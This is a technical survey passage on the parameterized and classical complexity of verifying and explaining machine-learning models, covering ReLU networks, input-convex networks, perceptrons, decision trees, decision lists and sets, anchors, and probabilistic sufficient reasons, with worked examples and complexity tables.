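The last question is whether a network with several outputs is injective. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, solve it for a single ReLU layer with $d$ inputs in about $(d+1)^d$ steps, multiplied by a polynomial. The algorithm searches for an input that its active neurons do not determine uniquely. At each step, it finds at most $d+1$ neurons such that, at every point in the remaining part of the space, at least one is active,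 and it branches on which one. Every branch adds an independent active neuron, and $d$ of those determine the input. For five inputs this means 7,776 branches, however many neurons the layer has, whereas $n^d$ is $10^{15}$ for $n = 1{,}000$ neurons. The paper also shows that verification is coNP-hard for one hidden layer on every input set that contains an open region, so no choice of box removes the hardness.

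### Layers and levels of the W-hierarchy

For networks with $\ell$ layers of weights, deciding whether the total is ever positive is W[$\ell-1$]-hard, so each added layer raises the level in the W-hierarchy by one. With two or more hidden layers, the reduction is from the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied by setting exactly $k$ variables to true. Each of the $k$ real inputs encodes the index of one of these variables. The first hidden layer decodes the indices, and each later layer evaluates one level of ANDs or ORs.

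The depth theorem for the smallest-change query uses majority circuits to bound the query's difficulty from above and below. Here only the lower bound is close. The best known upper bound for one hidden layer is W[P], a class that contains the whole W-hierarchy and allows circuits of any depth. The problem could be W[2]-hard even for one hidden layer. Froese and colleagues leave open whether the problem for $\ell$ layers is complete for W[$\ell-1$]. If it is, and the hierarchy is strict, no FPT-time procedure can turn every network with $\ell$ layers into an equivalent one with $\ell-1$ layers.

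If the number of layers is unlimited, the problem is NP-hard even with one real input, because the digits of that input can specify which variables are selected. For example, with ten variables numbered 0 to 9, the input 385 selects variables 3, 8 and 5. The network extracts one digit per hidden layer and then evaluates the formula. Limiting the number of inputs without limiting depth therefore does not give even an XP algorithm unless P = NP.

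### Random noise in the weights

These constructions use carefully chosen weights, but *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves that verification with many inputs remains hard when the weights have small random errors. An adversary chooses a network, and then every weight and bias receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $2^{-11}$, about 0.0005. Unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomized algorithm, no verifier that is always correct runs in polynomial expected time on every such network. This holds even with one hidden layer, inputs between 0 and 1, and at most three inputs per hidden neuron.

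The proof encodes a formula with $m$ clauses so that the network's largest total is one third of the greatest number of clauses that any assignment satisfies. It uses formulas that are either satisfiable or have at least 10% of their clauses unsatisfied under every assignment, and telling these two cases apart is NP-hard. The largest total is $m/3$ in the first case and at most $0.3m$ in the second, so a threshold halfway between these values leaves a margin of $m/60$, or about $0.017m$, on each side. The noise shifts the total by at most about $0.009m$ on average. Because the margin and this average shift both grow in proportion to $m$, the noise changes the answer with probability at most $e^{-m/8}$.

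The theorem assumes the worst choice of network before noise is added, so trained networks may still be easy to verify. It also does not affect networks with few inputs, whose linear regions can still be listed.

A harder question is whether any weights within small ranges around the given ones could produce an output that violates a specification. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) shows that this problem is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This holds even if every neuron outputs the weighted sum of its inputs unchanged. Such a network is a linear function when its weights are known, but unknown weights in successive layers multiply one another.

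### Input-convex networks

A network is input-convex if all the weights after the first layer are nonnegative. Its total is then a convex function of the input, which makes some explanation queries easier.

To check a sufficient reason for output 1, we compute the smallest total over the box. We can replace each equation $h=\mathrm{relu}(t)$ with the two inequalities $h\ge0$ and $h\ge t$. Raising $h$ above its true value never lowers the total, so a linear program finds the correct minimum in polynomial time.

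For output 0, we need the largest total, which is harder. Soltanalian gives an example with two neurons for each edge $ij$ of a graph:

$$\mathrm{relu}(x_i-x_j)+\mathrm{relu}(x_j-x_i)=|x_i-x_j|.$$

With inputs between 0 and 1, the largest sum over all edges is the greatest number of edges that can run between the two groups when the vertices are split in two. For a triangle, it is 2. Finding this number is the NP-hard problem Max Cut.

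A convex function on a box always reaches its largest value at a corner, so an algorithm can check a sufficient reason over a box by running an input-convex network on all $2^d$ corners, where $d$ is the number of free features. The check is therefore FPT in $d$ for networks of any depth, and takes about a million runs when $d = 20$.

The Lipschitz constant depends on how we measure the distance between inputs, and it does not always become easier to compute. For input-convex networks, Froese and colleagues compute it in polynomial time when the distance is the sum of the changes to all features ($L_1$), and with about $2^d$ linear programs when it is the largest single change ($L_\infty$). But in *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks*, Das, Froese and colleagues (2026) prove W[1]-hardness in the input dimension for every rational $p$ strictly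 between 1 and infinity, which includes ordinary straight-line distance ($p=2$). The hardness holds even with one hidden layer.

For straight-line distance and one hidden layer, the problem amounts to finding a set of hidden neurons whose weight vectors, scaled by their output weights, have the longest sum. If the scaled vectors are $(3,0)$, $(0,4)$ and $(-1,0)$, the longest sum is $(3,4)$, which has length 5, so the constant is 5. FPT algorithms can approximate the constant to any fixed relative accuracy, so the hardness applies only to computing it exactly.

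### Small weights

Counting completions for a perceptron takes polynomial time when the weights are small whole numbers. The dynamic-programming algorithm reads the features one at a time and records how many combinations give each weighted sum. The lender's rule approves an applicant if $2x_1+x_2+x_3\ge3$, and its table is:

| Features read | Sum 0 | Sum 1 | Sum 2 | Sum 3 | Sum 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
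| none | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1,x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $x_1,x_2,x_3$ | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

To add a feature with weight $w$, the algorithm computes each entry in the new row by adding the previous row's entry in the same column and its entry $w$ columns to the left. The last row has $2+1=3$ combinations with a sum of at least 3, which are the three approved inputs. Fixed features only change the bias, and negative weights only require columns for negative sums.

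If the $n$ weights are at most $W$ in size, the table has at most $nW+1$ columns. For 100 features and weights up to 10, the algorithm fills in about 100,000 entries instead of trying $10^{30}$ completions. If the table stores probabilities instead of counts, it gives the expected output when features are independent. Computing SHAP values for these perceptrons therefore also takes polynomial time, by the equivalence that Van den Broeck and colleagues proved.

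Barceló and colleagues show that counting the inputs for which an MLP outputs 1 stays #P-complete even with small weights. For example, a network can have one hidden neuron $\mathrm{relu}(1-x_u-x_v)$ for each edge $uv$ of a graph and output 1 exactly when all these neurons are 0. Every weight is 1 or $-1$ and no bias is above 1, but the inputs with output 1 are the graph's vertex covers, which are #P-complete to count.

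A table for an MLP would need a separate running sum for each neuron in the first hidden layer, so with $w$ such neurons each row has up to $(nW+1)^w$ entries. As with binarized networks, the algorithm is polynomial for any fixed $w$, since it can run the remaining layers on each combination of sums. With 100 features, three neurons in the first hidden layer and weights of 1 or $-1$, each row has up to about a million entries.

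Small weights do not make verification with real-valued inputs easy either. In the clique network, every hidden neuron uses at most two inputs, and the weights and biases are at most polynomial in the size of the graph.

### Considering only realistic inputs

A sufficient reason must hold for every completion, including ones that never occur. Suppose everyone who offers the lender collateral also has a steady income. Then, for the approved applicant $(1,1,1)$, collateral alone is a sufficient reason among realistic applicants. It fails in general only because of inputs such as $(0,1,1)$.

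Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, study explanations that ignore unrealistic inputs. They represent the realistic inputs by a second model $\pi$, a detector that outputs 1 on an input that could come from the data distribution and 0 on any other. A set $S$ is then a sufficient reason if

$$\forall z:\quad \pi(x_S;z_{\bar S})=1\ \Rightarrow\ f(x_S;z_{\bar S})=f(x).$$

This condition excludes some completions, but an algorithm now has to find completions that the detector accepts. The detector may accept every input, so in the worst case the query is at least as hard as before. It is also at least as hard as explaining the detector. Given any model $g$ whose output on $x$ we want to explain, let $f$ output 1 only on $x$, and let $\pi$ accept exactly the inputs on which $g$'s output differs from $g(x)$. A completion is then accepted and changes $f$'s output exactly when it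 changes $g$'s output. The detector rejects $x$ here, but an MLP detector could accept $x$ too without affecting the answer.

Distinguishing realistic inputs from unrealistic ones is often harder than the original prediction task, so the detector may well be a neural network even if the model is simple. The complexity then rises as follows:

| Query | FBDD | FBDD with MLP detector | Perceptron | Perceptron with MLP detector |
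|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | polynomial | NP-complete | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete | polynomial | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Count completions | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

If the model and the detector are both decision trees, the complexity does not rise. We can attach a copy of the model's tree to every accepting leaf of the detector's tree and label every rejecting leaf $f(x)$. This gives a single decision tree with the same explanations for $x$. Its size is at most about the product of the two trees' sizes. We can also combine a model and a detector that are both MLPs.

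Amir and colleagues make the same claim for FBDDs, but it fails in general unless P = NP. A logical formula can be encoded by treating every occurrence of a variable as a separate feature. One small FBDD can then check the clauses in turn, and another can check that all occurrences of the same variable have the same value. If the first is the model and the second is the detector, finding a realistic input that changes the output from 0 to 1 means finding an assignment that satisfies the formula.

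For perceptrons, the smallest-change query is NP-complete even when the detector is also a perceptron. Suppose the features have weights 3, 5 and 7, the model outputs 1 if the weighted sum is at least 12, and the detector accepts sums of at most 12. Starting from the all-zeros input, changing the output while keeping the input realistic requires a sum of exactly 12, here $5+7$. Finding numbers with an exact sum is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. Subset-sum is hard only when the numbers are large, so small weights help again. The query can then be solved in polynomial time by building a table of the fewest changes needed for each pair of sums, one for the model and one for the detector.

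An explicit list of realistic inputs can also replace the detector. Checking whether a set of features is a sufficient reason then takes one run of the model per listed input, even for an MLP. But finding a smallest sufficient reason can still be hard. For perceptrons, this takes polynomial time without the list, but with it the problem is NP-hard, and W[2]-hard in the size of the reason. The proof is a reduction from dominating set. Consider a perceptron that outputs 1 only if every feature is 1, and suppose the input to explain is all ones. For each vertex of a graph, the list contains an input with zeros at that vertex and its neighbours and ones elsewhere. A set of features is then a sufficient reason among the listed inputs exactly when it is a dominating set of the graph.

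## Trees, rule lists and rule sets: explanation size and model structure

Checking a sufficient reason is coNP-hard for neural networks and also for rule lists and rule sets, which look much simpler. The same check takes linear time on a decision tree. Ordyniak and colleagues analyze these differences using two kinds of parameters, explanation size and model structure.

### Decision lists and decision sets

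A term is a set of conditions, such as "$x=1$ and $y=0$", and a rule pairs a term with an output. In a decision list, the first rule whose term matches the input determines the output. The last rule has an empty term, which matches everything. Ordyniak and colleagues use this list as an example:

1. If $x=1$ and $y=1$, output 0.
2. Otherwise, if $x=0$ and $z=0$, output 1.
3. Otherwise, if $y=0$ and $z=1$, output 0.
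4. Otherwise, output 1.

A decision set consists of unordered terms and a default output. The model gives the default output if no term matches, and the other output otherwise. Rule 2 of the list is unnecessary, because the inputs it matches would otherwise reach rule 4 and get the same output. The list is therefore equivalent to a decision set with the terms "$x=1$ and $y=1$" and "$y=0$ and $z=1$" and the default output 1.

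On the input $(x,y,z)=(0,0,1)$, rule 3 gives the output 0. The set $\{y,z\}$ is the only sufficient reason with at most two features. Changing $y$ alone or $z$ alone makes the output 1, so each is a contrastive explanation.

The answer to a global query is a pattern of feature values that guarantees the same output for every input that matches it. The pattern $x=1$, $y=1$ guarantees the output 0, and $x=0$, $z=0$ guarantees 1.

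A small decision tree computes the same function. It tests $y$ at the root. If $y=0$, it tests $z$ and outputs $1-z$. If $y=1$, it tests $x$ and outputs $1-x$.

### Short explanations of decision trees

To change a tree's output, an input has to move to a leaf with the other label. The features that must change are those whose tests send the input away from that leaf's path. For $(0,0,1)$, the tree has two leaves with the other label:

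| Path to the leaf | Features that must change |
|---|---|
| $y=0$, $z=0$ | $z$ |
| $y=1$, $x=0$ | $y$ |

The smallest set in the last column is a smallest contrastive explanation. Barceló and colleagues proved that this query takes polynomial time. Another way to see this is that an algorithm can compute the set for every leaf and take the smallest.

A sufficient reason has to block all of these leaves, while a contrastive explanation needs only one suitable leaf. The sufficient reason must therefore contain at least one feature from every set in the column, which here means $\{y,z\}$. Finding a smallest such set is an instance of Hitting Set, which is W[2]-hard when parameterized by solution size.

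Ordyniak and colleagues prove that finding a smallest sufficient reason for a decision tree is W[2]-hard in the size $k$ of the reason, even when every path tests the features in the same order. As before, the query is in XP. If the decision tree has depth at most $d$, each set in the column has at most $d$ features, and a search tree can branch on which of them to include in the reason. The search tree has at most $d^k$ leaves, or 100,000 for $d=10$ and $k=5$, so the query is FPT in $d$ and $k$ together.

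Finding a subset-minimal reason takes polynomial time, but Bassan and colleagues note that it becomes NP-hard if the reason only has to be right with high probability.

Finding a smallest global explanation for a tree is W[1]-hard in the explanation's size, but not known to be NP-hard. The proof reduces from Multicolored Clique. It builds a small tree for each pair of colours, and a pattern of $k$ values can force all of these trees to output 0 only if it selects a clique. To combine the small trees into one tree without letting a pattern avoid some of them, the reduction uses new features to create $2^k$ branches and puts copies of all the small trees under each branch. A pattern that fixes $j$ of the features at the top leaves at least $2^{k-j}$ branches open, which is more than its remaining $k-j$ values, so at least one branch is untouched and all its small trees must output 0.

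The factor $2^k$ is acceptable in an fpt-reduction, but it can make the tree exponentially large when $k$ grows with the graph. The reduction therefore doesn't prove NP-hardness, though it still rules out a polynomial-time algorithm unless FPT = W[1].

### Why rules are harder to explain than trees

A tree lists the conditions for both outputs, since each leaf has its own path, while a decision set lists conditions for only one. The default output applies when every term fails, so finding an input that gets it means choosing a condition to violate in each term without contradictions. This is the satisfiability problem for logical formulas.

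This makes it hard to check even whether the empty set is a sufficient reason. A logical formula that is an OR of terms with three conditions each can be written as a decision set with default output 0. If the all-zeros input gets output 1, the empty set is a sufficient reason for that output exactly when the formula is always true, which is coNP-hard to decide. So even when no term has more than three conditions, finding a smallest sufficient reason is para-coNP-hard in the size of the reason, and finding a subset-minimal one is coNP-hard.

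Contrastive explanations are easier to find. Flipping every set of at most $k$ features is an XP algorithm here too, because every feature in a smallest contrastive explanation has to change; if one could keep its value, leaving it out would give a smaller explanation. However, the query is W[2]-hard for lists and sets, which strengthens the W[1]-hardness result in Ordyniak and colleagues' 2024 conference version.

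The query becomes FPT if the length of the longest term, $a$, is a parameter alongside $k$. The algorithm takes each rule with the other output as a target:

1. Change the features that prevent the target rule from matching.
2. If an earlier rule now matches, choose one of its conditions to violate, and branch on the choice. Leave alone any feature that has already changed or that the target rule mentions.
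3. Repeat until no earlier rule matches, or give up on a branch when it needs more than $k$ changes.

For the input $(0,0,1)$, the targets are rules 2 and 4. Reaching rule 2 requires changing only $z$. Rule 4 has no conditions, but rule 3 matches first, so the algorithm branches on $y$ and $z$. Changing $y$ is enough to reach rule 4, but changing $z$ makes rule 2 match, so $x$ has to change too. The smallest explanations the algorithm finds are $\{y\}$ and $\{z\}$.

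The running time is proportional to $a^k$ times the square of the list's size. With three conditions per term ($a=3$) and $k=5$, the search has at most 243 final branches per target, while 1,000 features have about $8\times10^{12}$ subsets of size five. The corollary in the 2025 version gives the number of terms as the parameter, but the proof is for term length.

The bound on $k$ is essential. Without it, even deciding whether any contrastive explanation exists is NP-hard for terms with three conditions.

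The comparison with trees depends partly on how compact the models are. A decision set for "at least one of 20 pairs of features has both values equal to 1" needs only 20 terms, while a tree for the same function needs more than a million leaves. There are $2^{20}$ inputs with exactly one 1 in each pair, and the function outputs 0 on all of them. Each input's path must test the zero in every pair to rule out a pair of 1s, so no two of these inputs can share a leaf. A polynomial-time algorithm for trees is of little help when the tree is this large.

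### One reduction for many models

Ordyniak and colleagues derive most of their hardness results from two properties that a class of models may have. Both concern a collection of feature sets, such as $\{a,b\}$, $\{b,c\}$ and $\{c,d\}$:

- A class is **set-modelling** if, for any such collection, we can quickly build a model that gives a chosen output exactly when the features with value 1 form one of the sets.
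- A class is **subset-modelling** if we can do the same for the condition that the features with value 1 include all of at least one set.

Decision lists and sets are subset-modelling, because each feature set can become a term. For the collection above, the terms are "$a=b=1$", "$b=c=1$" and "$c=d=1$", with default output 0. This one model encodes Hitting Set in two ways:

- On the all-zeros input, the output is 0. A sufficient reason has to hold enough features at 0 to prevent every term from matching, so it must contain a feature from each set.
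- On the all-ones input, the output is 1. A contrastive explanation has to switch off enough features to stop every term from matching, so it must also contain a feature from each set.

No feature is in all three sets, so the smallest explanation has two features in both cases, for example $b$ and $c$. The explanation is always the same size as the hitting set, so both queries are NP-hard, and W[2]-hard when parameterized by explanation size.

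Decision trees are set-modelling, because a tree can have one leaf labelled 1 for each set. For the same collection, the tree outputs 1 only on the inputs 1100, 0110 and 0011, in the order $a,b,c,d$. A sufficient reason for the all-zeros input must exclude all three, so it is still a hitting set. The tree also outputs 0 on the all-ones input, but changing that output only requires moving to the nearest of the three inputs. Set-modelling therefore implies hardness for sufficient reasons but not for contrastive explanations. Trees cannot also be subset-modelling unless P = NP, since their smallest contrastive explanations would then be NP-hard to find.

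### Treewidth and rank-width

Explanation size is one kind of parameter. Another is how simply the parts of a model connect to one another.

Treewidth measures how close a graph is to a tree. We cover the graph with overlapping groups of vertices and arrange the groups in a tree. Both endpoints of every edge must appear together in some group, and the groups that contain any given vertex must be connected in the tree. The treewidth is the size of the largest group minus one, in the arrangement that makes the largest group as small as possible. A tree with at least one edge has treewidth 1.

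Rank-width can also be small for graphs with many edges. Oum (2016), in *Rank-width*, describes it in terms of repeatedly splitting the vertices into two parts until only single vertices remain. Each part has a table with a row for every vertex inside it, a column for every vertex outside it, and a 1 for every edge between them. If the table has rank $r$ modulo 2, it has at most $2^r$ different rows, so the vertices inside connect to those outside in at most $2^r$ different ways. The rank-width is the largest rank among these tables, under the splitting that makes this largest rank as small as possible. A complete graph on 1,000 vertices has treewidth 999 but rank-width 1. An $n \times n$ grid has rank-width $n-1$.

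### From a model to an algorithm

Ordyniak and colleagues use these measures in a meta-theorem, a general result that supplies algorithms for many models at once. It has three steps.

The model is written as a Boolean circuit with any number of AND, OR and NOT gates, but only a constant number of majority gates. Here a majority gate has a threshold $t$ and outputs 1 if at least $t$ of its inputs are 1.

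**Write "$S$ is an explanation" as a formula about sets of gates.** A set $A$ of gates is consistent if it contains exactly the gates that have value 1 on some input. A formula can state this gate by gate. For example, an AND gate is in $A$ exactly when all its inputs are, and a NOT gate is in $A$ exactly when its input is not. If $o$ is the output gate, $S$ is a sufficient reason for $x$ when

$$\forall A:\ \bigl(A\text{ is consistent and agrees with }x\text{ on }S\bigr)\ \Rightarrow\ \bigl(o\in A\leftrightarrow f(x)=1\bigr).$$

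For a contrastive explanation, the formula instead states that some consistent set $A$ matches $x$ with the features in $S$ flipped, and that this flip changes the output. If the circuit has no majority gates, the length of either formula does not depend on the circuit's size.

These formulas belong to monadic second-order logic, which allows "for all" and "there exists" over vertices and sets of vertices. A theorem of Courcelle, Makowsky and Rotics, stated in Oum's survey, gives an algorithm that checks any fixed formula of this kind in time proportional to $n^3$ on graphs of bounded rank-width. The algorithm works through the decomposition from the smallest parts up. Vertices in a part that have the same connections to the rest of the graph are interchangeable from outside it, so the algorithm can summarize each part in a size that depends on the rank-width and the formula, but not on $n$.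 An optimizing version finds the smallest $S$ that satisfies the formula.

All the local and global explanation queries above are FPT in the rank-width of the circuit. Computing the rank-width exactly is NP-hard, but Oum's algorithm finds a decomposition of width at most $3k+1$, or shows that the rank-width exceeds $k$, in time proportional to $8^k n^4$.

Majority gates need a stronger logic that can compare the size of a set with a number. For this logic, Ordyniak and colleagues cite a theorem from *A logic-based algorithmic meta-theorem for mim-width* (Bergougnoux, Dreier and Jaffke, 2022). The theorem allows only "there exists" over sets, but the formulas for sufficient reasons and both kinds of global explanation contain "for all". The results for these three queries therefore need a further argument when the circuits have majority gates. The results for decision trees, lists and sets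 do not need this argument, because their circuits have no majority gates.

Bergougnoux and colleagues note that for full monadic second-order logic, the running time depends on the width through a tower of exponentials ($2^{2^{2^{\cdots}}}$) whose height grows with the length of the formula.

### Models with few leaves or few rules

To apply the theorem to a decision tree, let $m$ be the number of leaves with the less common label. The circuit contains an input gate and a NOT gate for each feature, an AND gate for each of the $m$ leaves, and an OR gate that combines the AND gates' outputs. Each AND gate checks the conditions on the path to its leaf. The circuit therefore outputs 1 exactly when the input reaches one of the $m$ leaves.

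Removing the $m$ AND gates leaves only the pairs of input and NOT gates and the isolated OR gate, which have treewidth 1. Adding each gate back raises the treewidth by at most 1, so the whole circuit has treewidth at most $m+1$. Ordyniak and colleagues then use a general bound to show that the rank-width is at most $3\cdot2^m$. Finding a smallest sufficient reason is therefore FPT in $m$, regardless of how many leaves have the other label.

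The example tree has two leaves of each label, so $m=2$ and the bound is 12, although the circuit has only nine gates. Oum gives a better bound for undirected graphs: a graph of treewidth $k$ has rank-width at most $k+1$. The circuit's gate types determine the direction of every connection, so we can ignore the directions and get a bound of $m+2$. For $m=10$, this lowers the bound from 3,072 to 12.

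For a decision tree, a direct algorithm avoids the tower of exponentials. If the $m$ leaves have the label opposite to the current output, a sufficient reason has to block only these leaves. The algorithm can keep a table of the fewest features that block each of the $2^m$ subsets of these leaves, updating every entry once per feature. With 20 such leaves and 100 features, this takes about 100 million updates. If the $m$ leaves have the same label as the output, the algorithm can try each subset of them as the leaves that stay reachable and work out which features must be fixed.

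The translation of a decision list is similar, except that it uses up to three gates per rule so that earlier rules take priority. With $\ell$ rules, the rank-width is at most $3\cdot2^{3\ell}$, or $3\ell+2$ if we ignore the directions of the connections. All the queries are therefore FPT in the number of rules, even if the rules are long and there are many features.

The main results are:

| Parameter | Tree, smallest contrastive | Tree, smallest sufficient | List or set, smallest contrastive | List or set, smallest sufficient |
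|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | polynomial | NP-hard | NP-hard | coNP-hard |
| Explanation size | polynomial | W[2]-hard, in XP | W[2]-hard, in XP | coNP-hard at size 0 |
| Explanation size and term length | does not apply | does not apply | FPT | coNP-hard at size 0 and length 3 |
| Leaves with the less common label, or number of rules | polynomial | FPT | FPT | FPT |

### What the theorem means for neural networks

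The meta-theorem does not cover neural networks in general. A neuron in a binarized network is active if at least $R$ of its inputs match their weights, so it is a majority gate with NOT gates on the inputs whose weight is $-1$. The theorem allows only a constant number of majority gates, and therefore only a constant number of neurons. Without this limit, the formula would grow with the network, because it needs a separate condition for each majority gate's threshold. Neurons with ReLU activations fit the theorem even less well, because their outputs are not limited to zeros and ones.

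The theorem has a consequence for sparse binarized networks that Ordyniak and colleagues do not state but that can be derived as follows. Suppose every neuron has at most $d$ incoming connections, and the network's graph, including its input features, has treewidth $t$.

1. AND, OR and NOT gates can replace each neuron. For instance, a neuron that needs two of three matches $l_1,l_2,l_3$ computes $(l_1\wedge l_2)\vee(l_1\wedge l_3)\vee(l_2\wedge l_3)$. In general, at most $2^d$ AND gates, $d$ NOT gates and one OR gate are enough.
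2. In the tree decomposition of the network, we replace each neuron with all the gates of its small circuit. Some group contained both ends of each connection before, and it still does. The treewidth of the new circuit is therefore at most $(t+1)(2^d+d+1)-1$.
3. The circuit has no majority gates, so the theorem of Courcelle, Makowsky and Rotics applies, including to formulas with "for all".

Finding a smallest sufficient reason or a smallest change is therefore FPT for $d$ and $t$ together, with no limit on depth or on the number of neurons. For example, a network might combine 1,024 features in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until one output remains. This network has 1,023 neurons, but $d=2$ and $t=1$, so the treewidth of its circuit is at most 13.

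Most networks are much more densely connected. Two fully connected layers of $w$ neurons already have treewidth $w$, and each neuron in the second layer has $w$ inputs. Limiting the inputs per neuron is not enough by itself. Neurons with at most three inputs can evaluate any formula with three literals per clause, so checking a sufficient reason is coNP-hard for $d=3$. The derivation does not determine the complexity when only the treewidth is small.

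### Explanations from samples of a black-box model

All these results assume full access to the model. *The Parameterized Complexity of Finding Concise Local Explanations* (Ordyniak, Paesani and Szeider, 2023) studies the case where only a list of inputs and the model's outputs is available. An anchor for an input $x$ is a set of features such that every listed example with a different output differs from $x$ in at least one of these features. Its coverage is the number of other examples that have the same output as $x$ and agree with $x$ on every feature in the anchor. The task is to find an anchor with at most $k$ features and coverage at least $c$.

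In one of their examples, seven inputs with six features differ from $x$ as follows:

| Example | Same output as $x$? | Features that differ from $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| $e_1$ | yes | 4, 5, 6 |
| $e_2$ | yes | 4 |
| $e_3$ | yes | 4, 6 |
| $e_4$ | yes | 2, 4, 5, 6 |
| $e_5$ | no | 1, 4, 5, 6 |
| $e_6$ | no | 3, 5, 6 |
| $e_7$ | no | 1, 3, 4, 6 |

Feature 6 alone is an anchor because $e_5$, $e_6$ and $e_7$ all differ from $x$ on it, but it covers only one example, $e_2$. The anchor $\{1,3\}$ has one more feature and covers all four examples with the same output as $x$.

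Finding a smallest anchor is again a Hitting Set problem, where the examples with other outputs correspond to the leaves with the other label in a tree. The query is in XP and is W[2]-hard in $k$, even without a coverage requirement. Checking an anchor is fast for any model because it only requires reading the list of examples. However, an anchor is not guaranteed to hold for inputs outside the list, so it may not be a sufficient reason for the model.

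Another useful parameter is $\delta$, the largest number of features in which any example with a different output differs from $x$. In the table, $\delta=4$. Ordyniak, Paesani and Szeider note that similar differences tend to be small in real datasets. An algorithm can pick an example that the anchor does not yet exclude and branch on the features in which it differs from $x$. The search tree has at most $\delta^k$ leaves, so the query is FPT for $\delta$ and $k$ together. A small $\delta$ is not enough without a small $k$, because the problem is NP-hard even for $\delta=2$. When every example with a different output differs from $x$ in exactly two features, the problem is Vertex Cover, with features as vertices and examples as edges.

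The query is also FPT in the rank-width of the graph that joins each example to the features in which it differs from $x$. Ordyniak, Paesani and Szeider show this with an algorithm that works up through the decomposition, recording the fewest features needed for each possible coverage and which kinds of examples still have to be excluded. The usual logical theorems do not directly give this result, because the anchor has to be small while its coverage is large.

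This result does not extend to twin-width, a more general measure that is also bounded for planar graphs. The query is para-NP-hard in twin-width, even with $\delta=2$ and no requirement on coverage. It becomes FPT if $k$ is also a parameter and a suitable decomposition is available. Adding the required coverage $c$ as another parameter does not change the complexity for any of the parameters in the study.

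## Allowing explanations to be right most of the time

An exact sufficient reason has to hold for every completion, so a few rare exceptions can force it to include many extra features. A $\delta$-sufficient reason tolerates some exceptions. It is a set $S$ of features that, held at their values in $x$, keep the output the same with probability at least $\delta$:

$$\Pr_z\bigl[f(x_S;z_{\bar S})=f(x)\bigr]\ge\delta.$$

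Unless stated otherwise, the open features are independent fair coin flips, so the probability is the fraction of completions with the same output. When $\delta=1$, a $\delta$-sufficient reason is an exact sufficient reason. For the approved loan applicant $(1,1,1)$, an exact reason needs two features, but income alone is a 3/4-sufficient reason because the lender approves three of the four completions.

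The reduction can be much larger, even for a small decision tree. Suppose a tree tests $x_1,\dots,x_{10}$ in turn and outputs 1 if they are all 1. At the first $x_i$ that is 0, it tests another feature $y_i$ and outputs its value. For the all-ones input, an exact reason must contain $x_i$ or $y_i$ for every $i$, since setting both to 0 changes the output, so the smallest exact reason has ten features. But fixing only $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ keeps the output the same about 94% of the time. The output can then change only if $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are all 1, which has probability 1/8, and even then it stays at 1 more than half the time.

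*Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) gives a more extreme example. A perceptron with 1,000 features has one weight of 1,000 and 999 weights of 1, and outputs 1 if the weighted sum is at least 1,250. For the all-ones input, every exact reason has at least 251 features, but a reason containing only the first feature is right more than 99.9999% of the time.

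### Adding a feature can lower the probability

Adding features to an exact sufficient reason always leaves it sufficient. Greedy deletion therefore finds a subset-minimal exact reason, because if no single feature can be dropped, no group of features can be either. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, by Arenas, Barceló, Romero and Subercaseaux, shows that a probabilistic reason can stop being sufficient when features are added.

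In their example, a tree with three features outputs 0 when exactly two features are 1, and outputs 1 otherwise. The input to explain is $(1,1,1)$, which has output 1. With no features fixed, five of the eight inputs give output 1, a probability of 5/8. Fixing one feature at 1 lowers the probability to 1/2, fixing a second leaves it at 1/2, and fixing all three raises it to 1.

With $\delta=5/8$, greedy deletion starts with all three features. Dropping any one of them lowers the probability to 1/2, which is below $\delta$, so the algorithm stops and returns all three, even though the empty set meets the threshold.

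Greedy deletion still works for monotone models if we can count completions in polynomial time, as we can for monotone decision trees and FBDDs. For an input with output 1, fixing a feature at 1 never lowers the probability of output 1, and fixing a feature at 0 never raises it. We can therefore drop the features fixed at 0 first. After that, dropping more features never raises the probability.

The failure may also be uncommon in practice. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) cites experiments on decision trees in which 99.8% of the approximate explanations were subset-minimal.

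### Where the relaxation makes the search harder

Allowing exceptions gives an algorithm more sets to choose from, but it also replaces a "for all" check with a count. For the main models, the effect is:

| Task | Exact reason | Probabilistic reason |
|---|---|---|
| Subset-minimal, decision tree | polynomial | NP-hard |
| Smallest, decision tree | NP-hard | NP-hard for every fixed $\delta$ |
| Smallest, perceptron | polynomial | as hard as counting (#P) |
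| Smallest, MLP | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete | $\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$-hard |

The class $\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$ contains problems whose yes-answers have short proofs that we can check quickly with the help of a counting algorithm. Subercaseaux and colleagues attribute the MLP result to a 2021 paper by Stephan Wäldchen and colleagues.

Counting is easy on a decision tree, so the hard part is choosing the features. The proof by Arenas and colleagues for subset-minimal reasons starts from a logical formula and an assignment to some of its variables. The other variables are set at random. It is NP-hard to decide whether some of the assigned variables can also be made random without lowering the expected number of satisfied clauses. A tree can represent this problem by using extra open features to pick a clause at random and then evaluating that clause, so the probability of output 1 equals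 the expected fraction of satisfied clauses. In this proof $\delta$ is part of the input, and the 2022 paper leaves open whether the explanation problem is also hard for a fixed $\delta$ below 1.

Approximation does not help in the worst case. Kozachinskiy (2023), in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, proves that for every $\varepsilon>0$, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish two very different kinds of tree with $n$ features:

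- some set of at most $n^\varepsilon$ features is a $(1-\varepsilon)$-sufficient reason;
- no set of fewer than $n-n^\varepsilon$ features is even an $\varepsilon$-sufficient reason.

For $n=10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the first kind has a reason with at most two features that is right 90% of the time. For the second kind, a reason needs at least 9,998 features to be right just 10% of the time.

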